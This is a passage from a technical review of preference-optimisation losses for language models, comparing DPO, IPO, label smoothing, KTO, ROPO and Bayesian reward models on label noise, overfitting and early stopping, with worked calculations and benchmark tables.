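This contradicts a common argument for IPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method as more robust to noisy labels because a mislabelled pair has "bounded influence". The final gap is bounded, since a wrong label on its own drives Δ to −5 and no further, but the gradient is not bounded. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the model ranks every pair by true quality with a gap of 4. The gradient with respect to Δ has magnitude 2 on each correctly labelled pair and 18 on each mislabelled one, so the mislabelled pairs contribute half of the total magnitude.

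### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on problems with two to four options, using a reference model that gives each option equal probability. They solved the problem exactly for two options, one of which always wins. IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. DPO gives it a probability of 1 at every τ.

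For the larger problems, a policy with one parameter per option was trained using Adam on batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement. Every setting was repeated with ten random seeds. On a dataset of three comparisons (A beats B, A beats C and B beats C), DPO learned always to choose A, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when τ was large. According to the formula for IPO's best policy, the probability of choosing A is 0.34 at τ = 10, 0.45 at τ = 1 and 0.96 at τ = 0.1.

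In another experiment, one option never won a comparison. DPO reduced that option's probability to zero at every τ, while under IPO its probability depended on τ. The paper lists the dataset for this experiment as only one win of A over B and one of B over A. Both methods would stay at the reference model with those two comparisons, so the printed dataset is presumably a mistake.

The last experiment used four options whose preferences no set of scores can fit. The first beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth option and DPO favoured the first. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference, which has very high log-odds.

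That explanation does not fit the minimum of the DPO loss. If all pairs are equally common, this minimum ranks the options by their average win rate, which is 75% for the fourth option and 50% for the first. Uneven sampling or unfinished training may have caused the difference. The simpler experiments still establish the main point, that τ keeps its effect under IPO when labels are unanimous. They involve no language model and no held-out comparisons, so they provide little evidence about text quality.

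### One family of losses

Tang and colleagues write DPO, IPO and the hinge as one family, f(βΔ), in which only the function f differs. Their requirement for f is that it is convex and slopes downward at zero, so that training starts by widening the gap. To see how such a loss keeps a model near its reference, they approximate it around Δ = 0:

f(βΔ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βΔ + ½f″(0)β²Δ².

In the second-order expansion of the loss around the reference model, the linear term widens the gap Δ and the quadratic term penalises any departure from the reference. Every smooth loss in the family therefore behaves like IPO near the reference. For the log-sigmoid loss, f′(0) = −1/2 and f″(0) = 1/4, so the approximation has its minimum at Δ = 2/β. At β = 0.1 this is a gap of 20, four times the IPO target of 5 at τ = 0.1.

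When the policy is further from the reference model, the strength of the regularisation depends on the tail of the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the three-option bandit with six losses at β = 1. The policy ended up always choosing the same option under the log-sigmoid, exponential and Savage losses, which keep falling as the gap Δ widens, but not under the hinge, squared and truncated squared losses. The truncated squared loss, (max(0, 1 − βΔ))², matches the squared loss until βΔ reaches 1 and is zero after that, so it doesn't penalise larger gaps.

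None of these losses controls the KL divergence directly. The quadratic term averages Δ² over answers in the dataset, whereas the gradient of the KL divergence depends on answers the model generates. In a summarisation experiment with the squared loss, the quadratic term and the KL divergence moved together at large β but only loosely at small β. Even where they moved together, the KL divergence changed by about ten times as much as the quadratic term.

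To compare the losses, Tang and colleagues had a preference model with 11 billion parameters relabel a summarisation dataset and judge the trained models. They trained smaller models for 20,000 steps with each loss and a range of β, testing them every 2,000 steps. With every loss, quality rose to a similar peak at a similar KL divergence and then fell. The squared losses peaked at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. The losses also had similar peaks when the models were trained on the original human labels and judged by the language model PaLM 2. Tang and colleagues conclude that the choice of β matters more than the choice of loss.

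### Curvature and a long training run

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, give a theoretical reason to prefer the squared loss. Let π* be the policy that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair. If a trained policy π has an expected loss within ε of this minimum, then on average over prompts

KL(π*‖π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½e^R · Cε/c.

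Here C measures how poorly the data cover π*'s answers, R bounds the size of the log-ratio gaps, and c is the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slope changes. Curvature matters because very different policies have almost the same loss where the loss is flat. The log-sigmoid loss falls by only 0.007 when z rises from 5 to 10, whereas moving z by 5 from the minimum of (z − 1)² raises that loss by 25. The squared loss has constant curvature, while the curvature of the log-sigmoid loss shrinks exponentially as the gap grows.

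One weakness of this comparison is that π* is a different policy for each loss. With the log-sigmoid loss, the theorem's assumptions hold if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. With the squared loss, they require the preference probability to be a linear function of the score gap z, (1 + z)/2. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, both gaps are 0.8, so the gap between A and C is 1.6 and A would have to beat C with a probability of 1.3, which is impossible. Agarwal and colleagues concede that this model is less realistic. The squared loss's tighter bound on the distance to π* therefore does not guarantee a better policy, because its π* may be worse.

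They tested the prediction on TL;DR by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model with either the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−βΔ)), or the squared loss, (βΔ − 1)². Training ran for 20,000 steps of 32 pairs each, with a small extra KL penalty. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, instructed to favour very short, high-quality summaries, then compared the trained models' summaries with the starting model's.

Summary quality improved at a similar rate under both losses at first and peaked at about 2,000 steps. It then collapsed under the log-sigmoid loss but stayed high under the squared loss. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell under either loss, but far more steeply under the log-sigmoid loss. The table shows the state at the end of training, with curvature measured in βΔ.

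| Loss | β | Average log-ratio gap | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.1 | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Squared | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2 |

The squared loss kept the gaps small, although they still averaged more than twice the target of 2. Replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution under the squared loss made the summaries slightly but consistently worse and did not cause collapse. This supports the view that the shape of the loss was the deciding factor in these runs.

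The results do not isolate the effect of curvature, because the squared loss also limits the gaps. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic-HH with DPO and IPO at several values of the coefficient, and GPT-4 scored the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Under both methods, the scores dropped once the model had moved far from its reference. The IPO loss has constant curvature in Δ, so vanishing curvature in Δ cannot have caused the drop under IPO, which is evidence against curvature as a full explanation.

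### Benchmark comparisons

Neither DPO nor IPO consistently does better on standard benchmarks. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a search for the best coefficient and learning rate for each method. It also lists results for both methods on Llama 3, taken from the SimPO paper. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports results for Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematical word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with the coefficient fixed at 0.1 for both methods. The table's first column gives the source of the coefficients. All results are percentages, and the AlpacaEval 2 results are length-corrected. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, a language model judges answers to difficult prompts.

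| Coefficients | Model | Test | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the SimPO paper | Llama 3 8B, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 | 14.4 |
| From the SimPO paper | Llama 3 8B, base | Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 17.8 |
| From the SimPO paper | Llama 3 8B, Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3 | 35.6 |
| From the SimPO paper | Llama 3 8B, Instruct | Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 30.5 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | GSM8K | 34.0 | 34.5 |
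| Fixed at 0.1 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 49.1 | 52.2 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 83.9 | 81.4 |
| Tuned for each method | Llama 3.2 3B | TL;DR | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| Tuned for each method | Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 19.1 |

IPO did clearly worse on AlpacaEval 2, where the standard errors are about 0.8 points, but the differences on Arena-Hard are within the margin of error. In Li's experiments, IPO was ahead at 1.5 billion parameters by more than the variation between seeds, but behind at 7 billion. Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other losses, including IPO, using five seeds each. None beat DPO significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Li estimates that the loss function accounts for about 1 percentage point of accuracy and model size for about 50.

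With tuning, the two methods were almost equal on TL;DR and on Arena-Hard with the 8B model. With Mistral 7B as the base model, IPO had the best length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 result of eight methods, so its weak result in the SimPO baselines does not mean it generally fails on that benchmark.

### How much does tuning explain?

Setting β and τ to the same number does not make a comparison of DPO and IPO fair. When both are 0.1, IPO stops widening a pair's gap at 5, where DPO's gradient still has three quarters of its initial strength. The tuned runs show how far apart the best values of β and τ are. The table also lists the gap 2/β, where DPO's quadratic approximation has its minimum, and IPO's actual target, 1/(2τ).

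| Model and data | Best β, DPO | 2/β | Best τ, IPO | 1/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 0.05 | 40 | 0.005 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 200 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 667 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 400 | 0.001 | 500 |

The best τ was 3 to 10 times smaller than the best β, but the corresponding gaps differ by a factor of at most 2.5. Tuning therefore made the two losses similar over the relevant range of gaps. It also made IPO's finite target nearly irrelevant. The average gap in Kruzhilov's runs never rose much above 150. At that gap, an IPO loss with a target of 500 still has 70% of its initial slope, and DPO at β = 0.003 has 78%. If the gaps in the tuned runs were similar, both losses were nearly linear, and most pairs never came near IPO's target.

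This probably explains much of the disagreement about peak quality. Li's experiments used a target of 5, which is a hundred times smaller than the best targets on UltraFeedback. That target may have helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model and held back the larger one, but only a separate search for the best target at each size could confirm this. The best target also depends on the task. Mathematical answers are either right or wrong, so a wide gap between a right answer and a wrong one need not be a sign of overfitting.

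Tuning explains less of the collapse that Agarwal and colleagues observed. They tried only three values of β, and the log-sigmoid loss did best at the smallest, 0.1, so an even smaller value may work better. But a smaller β usually lets a model move further from its reference, which would not obviously prevent a collapse. Their learning rate, 0.0001, was also about ten times the one Tang and colleagues used on similar data.

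The length of training matters too. The peak came after about 64,000 pairs in a run that processed 640,000. The tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues used a version of TL;DR with 73,396 training pairs. On that dataset, the peak would fall within the first epoch and the end of the run in the ninth. The tuned runs lasted one epoch. IPO's advantage in the longer run is therefore compatible with equal results in short runs, because the finite target starts to matter only when training would otherwise push the gaps past it.

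A fixed target can also hold a model back. Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference during training, either by blending the current model into it at every step or by replacing it at regular intervals. Since IPO measures Δ from the reference, each replacement resets Δ to zero and lets the model move by up to another 1/(2τ). With blending, they gave the current model a weight of 0.8 at every step, so the reference followed it closely and Δ stayed near zero.

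On AlpacaEval 2, blending raised the base Llama model's length-corrected win rate from 14.4% to 29.5% with IPO and from 18.2% to 27.3% with DPO. Part of these gains may come from other differences between these runs and the baselines, which another team trained. Still, IPO gained more than DPO from blending, which removes the fixed limit on the total gap.

None of these comparisons isolates repeated training on few labels, where IPO should be most useful. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) offers indirect evidence, which is not encouraging. It compared ways of choosing which answers to label, using the results to train models with DPO, IPO and SimPO. With randomly chosen pairs, IPO and SimPO did remarkably well compared with DPO, but only on large datasets. DeltaQwen, a selection method that worked with DPO, did much worse with the other two losses. DRTS and DeltaUCB were among the best methods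 with all three losses and needed far fewer pairs to reach their top performance, so the choice of pairs saved more labels than the change of loss.

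## Do softened labels and bounded losses work better?

IPO gets its finite target by replacing the log-sigmoid loss with a square. Label smoothing keeps the log-sigmoid loss and changes the label, treating each recorded preference as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of 1:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(z) − ε · log σ(−z).

The slope in z is σ(z) − (1 − ε), which is zero at

z = log((1 − ε)/ε).

The target gap is 2.2 for ε = 0.1, 2.9 for ε = 0.05 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. Kruzhilov lists the DPO version as cDPO. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, its target log-ratio gap is 22. Unlike a squared loss, the smoothed loss has a bounded slope. The slope's magnitude is at most 1 − ε when the loss widens the gap of a misranked pair, and at most ε when it narrows a gap beyond the target.

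### How much smoothing is enough?

Suppose that a pair has one label, shares no features with other pairs, and has a true preference of 0.8. A second label would agree with the first with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The best prediction for the answer that won is then 0.68, which requires smoothing of ε = 0.32 and gives a target gap of 0.75. With ε = 0.1, the average loss on fresh labels is 0.81, which is worse than the 0.693 from predicting 0.5 for every pair. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so the same reasoning would give ε = 0.27 and a target gap near 1. Real pairs share features, which justifies less smoothing, but the example shows that a finite target can still be far too high.

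Smoothing also distorts pairs that have plenty of labels. If a pair has many labels and 80% of them agree, smoothing at ε = 0.1 lowers the best prediction from 0.80 to 0.74 and the best gap from 1.39 to 1.05. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that flipping a share η of the labels at random has the same effect, moving DPO's best prediction from P to P + (1 − 2P)η, which is also 0.74 for P = 0.8 and η = 0.1. Smoothing therefore cannot undo label noise, and applying it to labels that already contain 10% random flips lowers the best prediction further, to 0.69.

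In the one direct comparison on RewardBench, by Xie and colleagues, smoothing lowered the average accuracy of both reward models.

### Raters who sometimes answer at random

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better option is. Half of the random answers are right by chance, so the predicted probability of the observed label becomes

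0.9 · σ(z) + 0.05.

This can never exceed 0.95 or fall below 0.05. It looks like label smoothing, but the loss, minus the logarithm of this probability, has no finite target for a unanimous pair. Its slope is

−0.9 · σ(z)σ(−z) / (0.9 · σ(z) + 0.05),

which is negative at every finite gap. The loss approaches a floor of 0.051 without reaching it, and the gap grows as log t, as it does with the plain loss.

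The random-rater assumption widens some gaps. If 80% of many labels agree, the best gap is 1.61 instead of 1.39, because the loss treats part of the disagreement as random answers. If 95% or more agree, the best gap is infinite. The assumption corrects for noise presumed to be in the labels already, whereas label smoothing adds artificial noise. This correction is right if raters err at the assumed rate, but it doesn't protect against a few labels agreeing by chance.

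The bounded loss does help with wrong labels. It cannot exceed 3.0, and its gradient magnitude on a misranked pair peaks at 0.63 near z = −1.5, then shrinks as z becomes more negative. At z = −5 it is 0.11, compared with 0.99 for the plain loss.

### Labels that follow the model

Smoothing at a fixed rate treats a preference backed by a thousand comparisons and a preference backed by one in the same way. Iterative data smoothing, the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, softens labels at different speeds. Each epoch has two steps. The model first trains on the current labels. Every label then moves part of the way towards the model's new prediction:

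new label = (1 − γ) · old label + γ · σ(z),

where γ is the label rate. Labels start at 1 for the answer that won.

The intended effect depends on whether the label or the score gap changes faster. If a comparison is rare, training barely changes the gap, so the model keeps predicting about 1/2 and the label drifts toward that value before the model has learned the original label. If a comparison is common, the win probability implied by the gap reaches the observed share of wins while the labels are still close to their original values.

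Zhu and colleagues analyse this with two differential equations, whose only resting point is a gap of 0 and a label of 1/2. If these equations were accurate, training for too long would erase everything the model had learned, and the step sizes would have to be chosen so that common pairs were learned long enough before their labels decayed. But the equations use one label y for all comparisons of A and B, giving A a label of y where it won and 1 − y where it lost. In the algorithm itself, both labels move towards the same prediction for A, so training can settle at any gap as long as the labels match the prediction.

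The step sizes still matter, because they determine where training comes to rest. Let a be the learning rate times the number of comparisons of A and B, and q the share that A won. In continuous time, the gap grows at a rate of a · (average label − σ(z)), and the average label falls at a rate of γ · (average label − σ(z)). The two changes stay in a fixed proportion, so a pair that shares no parameters with others ends at

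z = (a/γ) · (q − σ(z)).

| a/γ | Final gap, all labels agree | Prediction | Final gap, 80% agree | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 5.25 | 0.995 | 1.38 | 0.80 |

A pair compared a thousand times has a ratio a thousand times larger than that of a pair compared once. With suitable step sizes, the gap for the first pair ends near its correct value, and the gap for the second ends near zero. If γ is too small, a single label still produces a large gap. If γ is too large, the model learns little even from pairs compared often.

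Zhu and colleagues ran a single-seed bandit simulation with a learning rate of 0.01 and a label rate of 0.001. The loss over all pairs fell and then levelled off, and a policy that maximised the smoothed scores reached the best true reward.

In the language-model test, the standard loss on held-out pairs began to rise after one to two epochs, while the loss with iterative smoothing kept falling until it levelled off at all three model sizes. Larger models improved more after the first epoch. Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models estimate the new labels more accurately.

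These runs used a label rate of 0.7, which is far outside the range the theory covers. The theory requires the labels of common pairs to stay nearly unchanged, but at this rate an original label keeps only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of its weight after three epochs. If a pair's prediction hardly changes, the slope of its loss shrinks to 30% of its previous size with each epoch, so the slopes over all epochs add up to at most 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … = 1.43 times the slope in the first epoch. The method therefore resembles stopping after about one and a half epochs, close to where the standard loss performed best.

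Zhu and colleagues also found that restoring the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch helped, because unsuitable labels in one epoch can damage the model. They chose checkpoints on a validation set and drew the curves from separate test data, so the curves are not biased by selection on the test set. But restoring checkpoints is a form of early stopping, and no experiment separates its effect from that of the softened labels.

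The reinforcement-learning results are harder to attribute to early stopping. Training of the standard reward model was also stopped at its lowest evaluation loss, but using that model still led to overoptimisation, whereas the true reward kept rising with the smoothed model. On TL;DR, the two reward models differed little in loss and accuracy, yet the language models trained with them still differed significantly in true reward.

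A second version of the method keeps the labels unchanged and multiplies each pair's loss by a confidence weight, max(2c − 1, 0), where c follows the model's prediction for the winner. The true scores are a stationary point of this version when data are unlimited, but it overfitted in preliminary experiments. The formula suggests that this happens because, on a pair with a single label, a wider score gap raises the confidence and therefore the weight, and the loss still has no minimum.

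### A Bayesian reward model

Bayesian statistics offers a more principled way to decide how far one label should move a prediction. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a reward model, ICRM, to output a probability distribution over the preference probability. After processing N example pairs that illustrate what counts as better, ICRM gives each of the two answers a utility and a confidence. The difference between the utilities gives the mean prediction p = σ(z), and the confidences together give a concentration k, which is higher when the model is more confident in its prediction. The distribution is Beta(pk, (1 − p)k), a standard family for unknown probabilities.

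The loss has two terms:

−(average of log x) + λ · KL(Beta(pk, (1 − p)k) ‖ uniform),

where x is a probability drawn from the distribution. The first term rewards the model for making the observed label likely. The second penalises distance from a uniform distribution, in which every preference probability is equally plausible. As p approaches 1, this penalty grows without limit and outweighs the first term. Hong, Tang and Wang prove that the loss for a single comparison has exactly one minimum, at Beta(1 + 1/λ, 1). The best prediction and gap are then

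p = (1 + 1/λ)/(2 + 1/λ) and z = log(1 + 1/λ).

This is the Bayesian estimate for someone who starts with a uniform belief and sees the chosen answer win all of 1/λ comparisons. At λ = 1, one label counts as one win, so the best prediction is 2/3 and the gap is 0.69. At λ = 0.1, one label counts as ten wins, so the best prediction rises to 0.92 and the gap to 2.4, close to the values for label smoothing at ε = 0.08.

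In the main experiments the weight is λ/N, so the penalty weakens as the number of examples grows. With λ = 0.1 and 16 examples, the target gap is 5.1 and the predicted probability is 0.994, which is close to certainty even though the theorem rules certainty out. The theorem guarantees only that the gap for each comparison is finite. A finite gap can still favour the wrong option, so this is weaker than the protection against overoptimisation that Hong, Tang and Wang say the result guarantees.

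Training used one epoch of the Skywork preference data, with 1 to 16 examples before each pair. The model based on Qwen3-4B scored 60.5% on RM-Bench with one example and 70.8% with 64. A standard reward model trained on the same data scored 70.2% with no examples, so the main gain is the ability to adapt to examples.

To test the effect of the KL term, the researchers reversed the labels on a share of the examples and compared that share with the share of the model's judgements that followed the reversed standard. With 32 examples, the average difference between the two shares was 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model trained with examples, 0.25 for ICRM without the KL term, 0.14 with a constant KL weight and 0.10 with a weight of λ/N. The KL penalty, rather than the Beta distribution alone, therefore made the model's judgements follow the proportion of reversed labels more closely. Whether this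 is ideal is debatable, since a judge who sees 30% of examples reversed could reasonably follow the majority every time.

They also used the reward models to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics by reinforcement learning.

| Source of reward | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2 |
| Exact check of the answer | 50.4 |
| Standard reward model | 51.4 |
| ICRM, λ = 0.5 | 50.2 |
| ICRM, λ = 0.1 | 53.8 |

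The more strongly regularised version did worse than the standard reward model. With 500 problems, each result has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences among the trained models could be due to chance. The reward models trained for only one epoch, so the experiments do not test whether the KL term prevents the overfitting that appears in later epochs.

### KTO and the plain sigmoid

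Softened labels limit the gap on pairs the model ranks correctly, but they still push hard on pairs that it ranks wrongly with confidence. Losses that saturate on both sides do the reverse. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, arrived at such a loss from prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO needs only single answers marked good or bad. With L = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and a reference point R based on the model's KL divergence from the reference model, the loss for a good answer is

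λ · (1 − σ(β(L − R))),

where λ is a weight. For a bad answer, the sign inside the sigmoid changes.

Kruzhilov's table of DPO variants lists KTO with a log-sigmoid loss instead, which would saturate on one side only. This contradicts the original derivation, in which Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the logistic function because it is concave for gains and convex for losses, whereas the log-sigmoid is concave everywhere. *MR-Align* (2025) also restates the loss without a logarithm. For a good answer with β(L − R) = −5, the slope of the table's loss is about 150 times too large, the reverse of Wang's error about DPO.

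The plain sigmoid is robust to random label errors for a simple reason. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, flipping a share η of the labels turns a pair's average loss σ(−z) into

(1 − η) · σ(−z) + η · σ(z) = η + (1 − 2η) · σ(−z).

If fewer than half of the labels are flipped, the errors shrink the loss and add a constant without moving its minimum. The same holds for KTO if good and bad answers have equal weights and R is fixed. However, the minimum no longer depends on the strength of the preference, so even if only 51% of a pair's labels favour one answer, the loss is lowest when the gap is infinite.

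In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO matched or exceeded DPO with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when it was trained on preference pairs split into single answers. It could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies KTO to image generators, describes the method as resilient to noisy preferences. But KTO also uses a different reference point from DPO and learns from single answers, in addition to dropping the logarithm from the loss, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes helps.

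### ROPO, a compromise

Liang and colleagues designed ROPO specifically for wrong labels, citing estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy. They replace DPO's slope factor σ(−z) with

4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−z) · (1 + ασ(z)), with α ≥ 1.

Integrating this slope shows that the loss is a mixture of the two sigmoid losses:

4α/(1 + α)² · (−log σ(z) + α · σ(−z)).

ROPO saturates only partly on badly misranked pairs. Its gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, and at α = 10 it levels off at 0.33, a third of its maximum.

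The table's second column shows how hard each loss pushes on a pair misranked by 5, which may be mislabelled or just hard. The third shows the share of the total push that comes from wrong labels in the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled and all score gaps equal 2.

| Loss | Push at z = −5 | Share from wrong labels | Best gap if 80% agree | Best gap if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
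| Plain log-sigmoid | 0.99 | 45% | 1.39 | infinite |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.1 | 0.89 | 82% | 1.05 | 2.20 |
| Random rater, 10% | 0.11 | 37% | 1.61 | infinite |
| ROPO, α = 10 | 0.35 | 16% | 3.50 | infinite |
| Plain sigmoid | 0.007 | 10% | infinite | infinite |

The losses that best resist wrong labels make the model most overconfident, and they train it very little on hard pairs whose labels are correct. Label smoothing and the hinge loss have the opposite weakness, because once correctly labelled pairs reach their target, almost all of the training signal comes from wrongly labelled pairs.

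Liang and colleagues also prove that the DPO loss poorly separates clean labels from noisy ones before training has converged. If 30% of labels are flipped and the true preference is 60%, the model's predicted preference must be within 4 percentage points of its optimum before a clean pair is sure to have a lower loss than a noisy one. ROPO therefore alternates between training with the new loss and discarding the pairs with the highest loss, and it samples new answers to compensate for the discarded pairs.

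Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets. When they flipped up to 40% of the labels, the win rate fell by at most 4%, and ROPO's lead over other methods grew with the noise. These results support ROPO as a whole rather than its loss alone, because filtering and new answers also contribute. Random flips are also easier to detect than typical human errors because they affect obvious pairs as often as close ones. According to the team's theorem, random flips below 50% shrink the gaps between answers in DPO's optimal solution without reversing any ranking. With unlimited data, DPO would still learn the right order, so the damage from such flips must come largely from having too few labels to average them out.

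### Did two-sided saturation harm KTO?

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH with β = 0.1. During KTO training, the average answer length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 and the win rate dropped by 6.64%. They suggest that two-sided saturation is responsible. Training on early examples can lower the probability of good answers that appear later in the data. When the model reaches those answers, L − R may be so negative that the sigmoid is flat and training cannot restore their probability.

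They did not test this hypothesis, and two results count against it as the main cause. In the same experiment, DPO also produced much longer answers and a substantial drop in win rate, even though its gradient stays strong on such answers. With β tuned, KTO clearly did better than DPO on this dataset. The effect may also be too small. At β = 0.1, KTO's slope falls to half its maximum only when L − R reaches about −18. In Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run with a smaller Pythia model on the same dataset, chosen answers lost 11.9 nats on average, which would leave KTO's slope at 71% of its maximum if R were zero. A direct test would train KTO with and without the logarithm and keep everything else the same.

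### Soft labels for answers that nobody compared

Guo and colleagues propose their own method, PRO, based on a way of splitting the log-sigmoid loss. For one pair, the split is

−log σ(z) = −z/2 + KL(1/2 ‖ σ(z)) + log 2,

where the KL term compares a fair coin with the model's prediction. The first term pushes the gap wider with a constant force of 1/2. The second pulls the prediction back to even odds, with a force that approaches 1/2 as the gap grows but never reaches it. The push always wins by a little, which is why the loss has no minimum. Multiplying the KL term by 1.25 is enough to create one, at a prediction of 0.9, and is equivalent to label smoothing at ε = 0.1.

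PRO extends this pull to answers outside the dataset. It treats them all as one combined answer and compares it with each labelled answer, using a soft label of 1/2. The combined answer has a probability close to 1 before and after training, so these comparisons in effect pull each labelled answer towards its probability under the reference model. For a single preference pair, the loss is lowest when βL is 0.76 for the chosen answer and −0.76 for the rejected one, a score gap of 1.5. Unlike DPO or ordinary label smoothing, this loss also determines the chosen answer's probability, so it rises if both answers become less likely together from this minimum.

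In the Pythia experiment, PRO's answer length and win rate stayed steady. With Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, PRO had a length-corrected win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4% for DPO and 17.4% for KTO, each at its best β.

Guo and colleagues also tested a version of PRO for single answers after discarding 99% of the good answers in Anthropic-HH. With the KL weight at the usual 2.5, PRO's win rate was only 5.6%, while KTO's was 22.6%. Both models produced many repeated and meaningless tokens, and raising β tenfold or a hundredfold did not solve the problem. Raising PRO's KL weight to 17.5 brought its win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% it had reached with the full dataset. The usual weight had worked well with all the data, so the KL weight has to be retuned when labels become scarce.

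## When should training stop, and what should be monitored?

Required margins, finite targets and softened labels all change the loss, and each adds a setting that developers have to tune. Early stopping keeps the log-sigmoid loss but ends training before the scores grow too large. Developers still have to choose the number of training steps, and they need some measurement to do so.

### Why stopping early regularises

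Gradient descent learns from common comparisons much sooner than from rare ones. Zhu and colleagues analyse the simplest case, a single gradient step, which moves each answer's score in proportion to its net wins. Suppose a dataset compares A with B 1,000 times, with 731 wins for A, and C with D once, with a win for C. A has 462 net wins and B has −462, so they differ by 924, while C and D differ by 2. If the step is just large enough to give A and B their correct gap of 1, the gap between C and D is 0.002, though it would grow without limit if training continued.

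Many small steps have a similar effect. With time t measured as in the earlier calculation, the gap z for a pair with one label, such as C and D, grows at a rate of σ(−z). The gap between A and B grows at a rate of 1,000 · (0.731 − σ(z)) and reaches 0.99 at t = 0.022, when the gap between C and D is only 0.011. The gap between C and D doesn't reach 1 until t = 2.7, about 120 times as long as A and B took to reach 0.99.

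A single step also loses much of the information in the labels, and Zhu and colleagues note that its scores may still be far from the true ones. With the step size above, a pair whose better answer wins 950 of 1,000 comparisons gets a gap of 1.9, when the correct gap is 2.9. Ten unanimous labels give a gap of only 0.02, even though they are good evidence. Stopping somewhat later corrects most of this. At t = 0.2, the pair with 950 wins is close to its correct gap, ten unanimous labels give a gap of 0.79, and one label gives 0.10.

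These calculations give every answer its own score. In most preference datasets, each pair has only one label, so a real model gets this protection through features that answers share. Stopping early favours features that occur in many pairs, but it cannot distinguish rare features that matter from rare features that don't.

### What each stopping rule misses

Reward models are usually trained for a single epoch, which avoids the need for held-out data to decide when to stop. But the amount of training in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. At 32 pairs per step, one epoch is about 6 steps for 200 pairs and 3,125 steps for 100,000. One epoch can be too long, since InstructGPT's reward model overfitted within one epoch and some DPO models got worse after a quarter of one. It can also be too short. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used DPO to improve forecasts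 and found that accuracy levelled off only at the fifth epoch for Phi-4 14B and the fourth for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Those runs trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have slowed overfitting.

Stopping at the lowest held-out loss adapts the length of training to the dataset and limits overconfidence. With reward models, it may stop training too early, because the loss can rise while the ranking still improves. Rescaling the scores separates overconfidence from ranking quality. In the earlier example, accuracy rose from 80% to 85% while the loss rose from 0.51 to 0.90. If developers multiply each checkpoint's scores by the constant that minimises its loss, the losses become 0.50 and 0.42, so the later checkpoint now has the lower loss. Rescaling doesn't help with DPO, because the scores come from the model's own probabilities and multiplying them by a constant after training doesn't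 change the text the model generates.

The held-out DPO loss depends only on the difference in implicit reward between the two answers in each pair, so it misses probability that moves to answers nobody compared. Barla and colleagues consider it unreliable for early stopping because it is only a loose proxy for answer quality.

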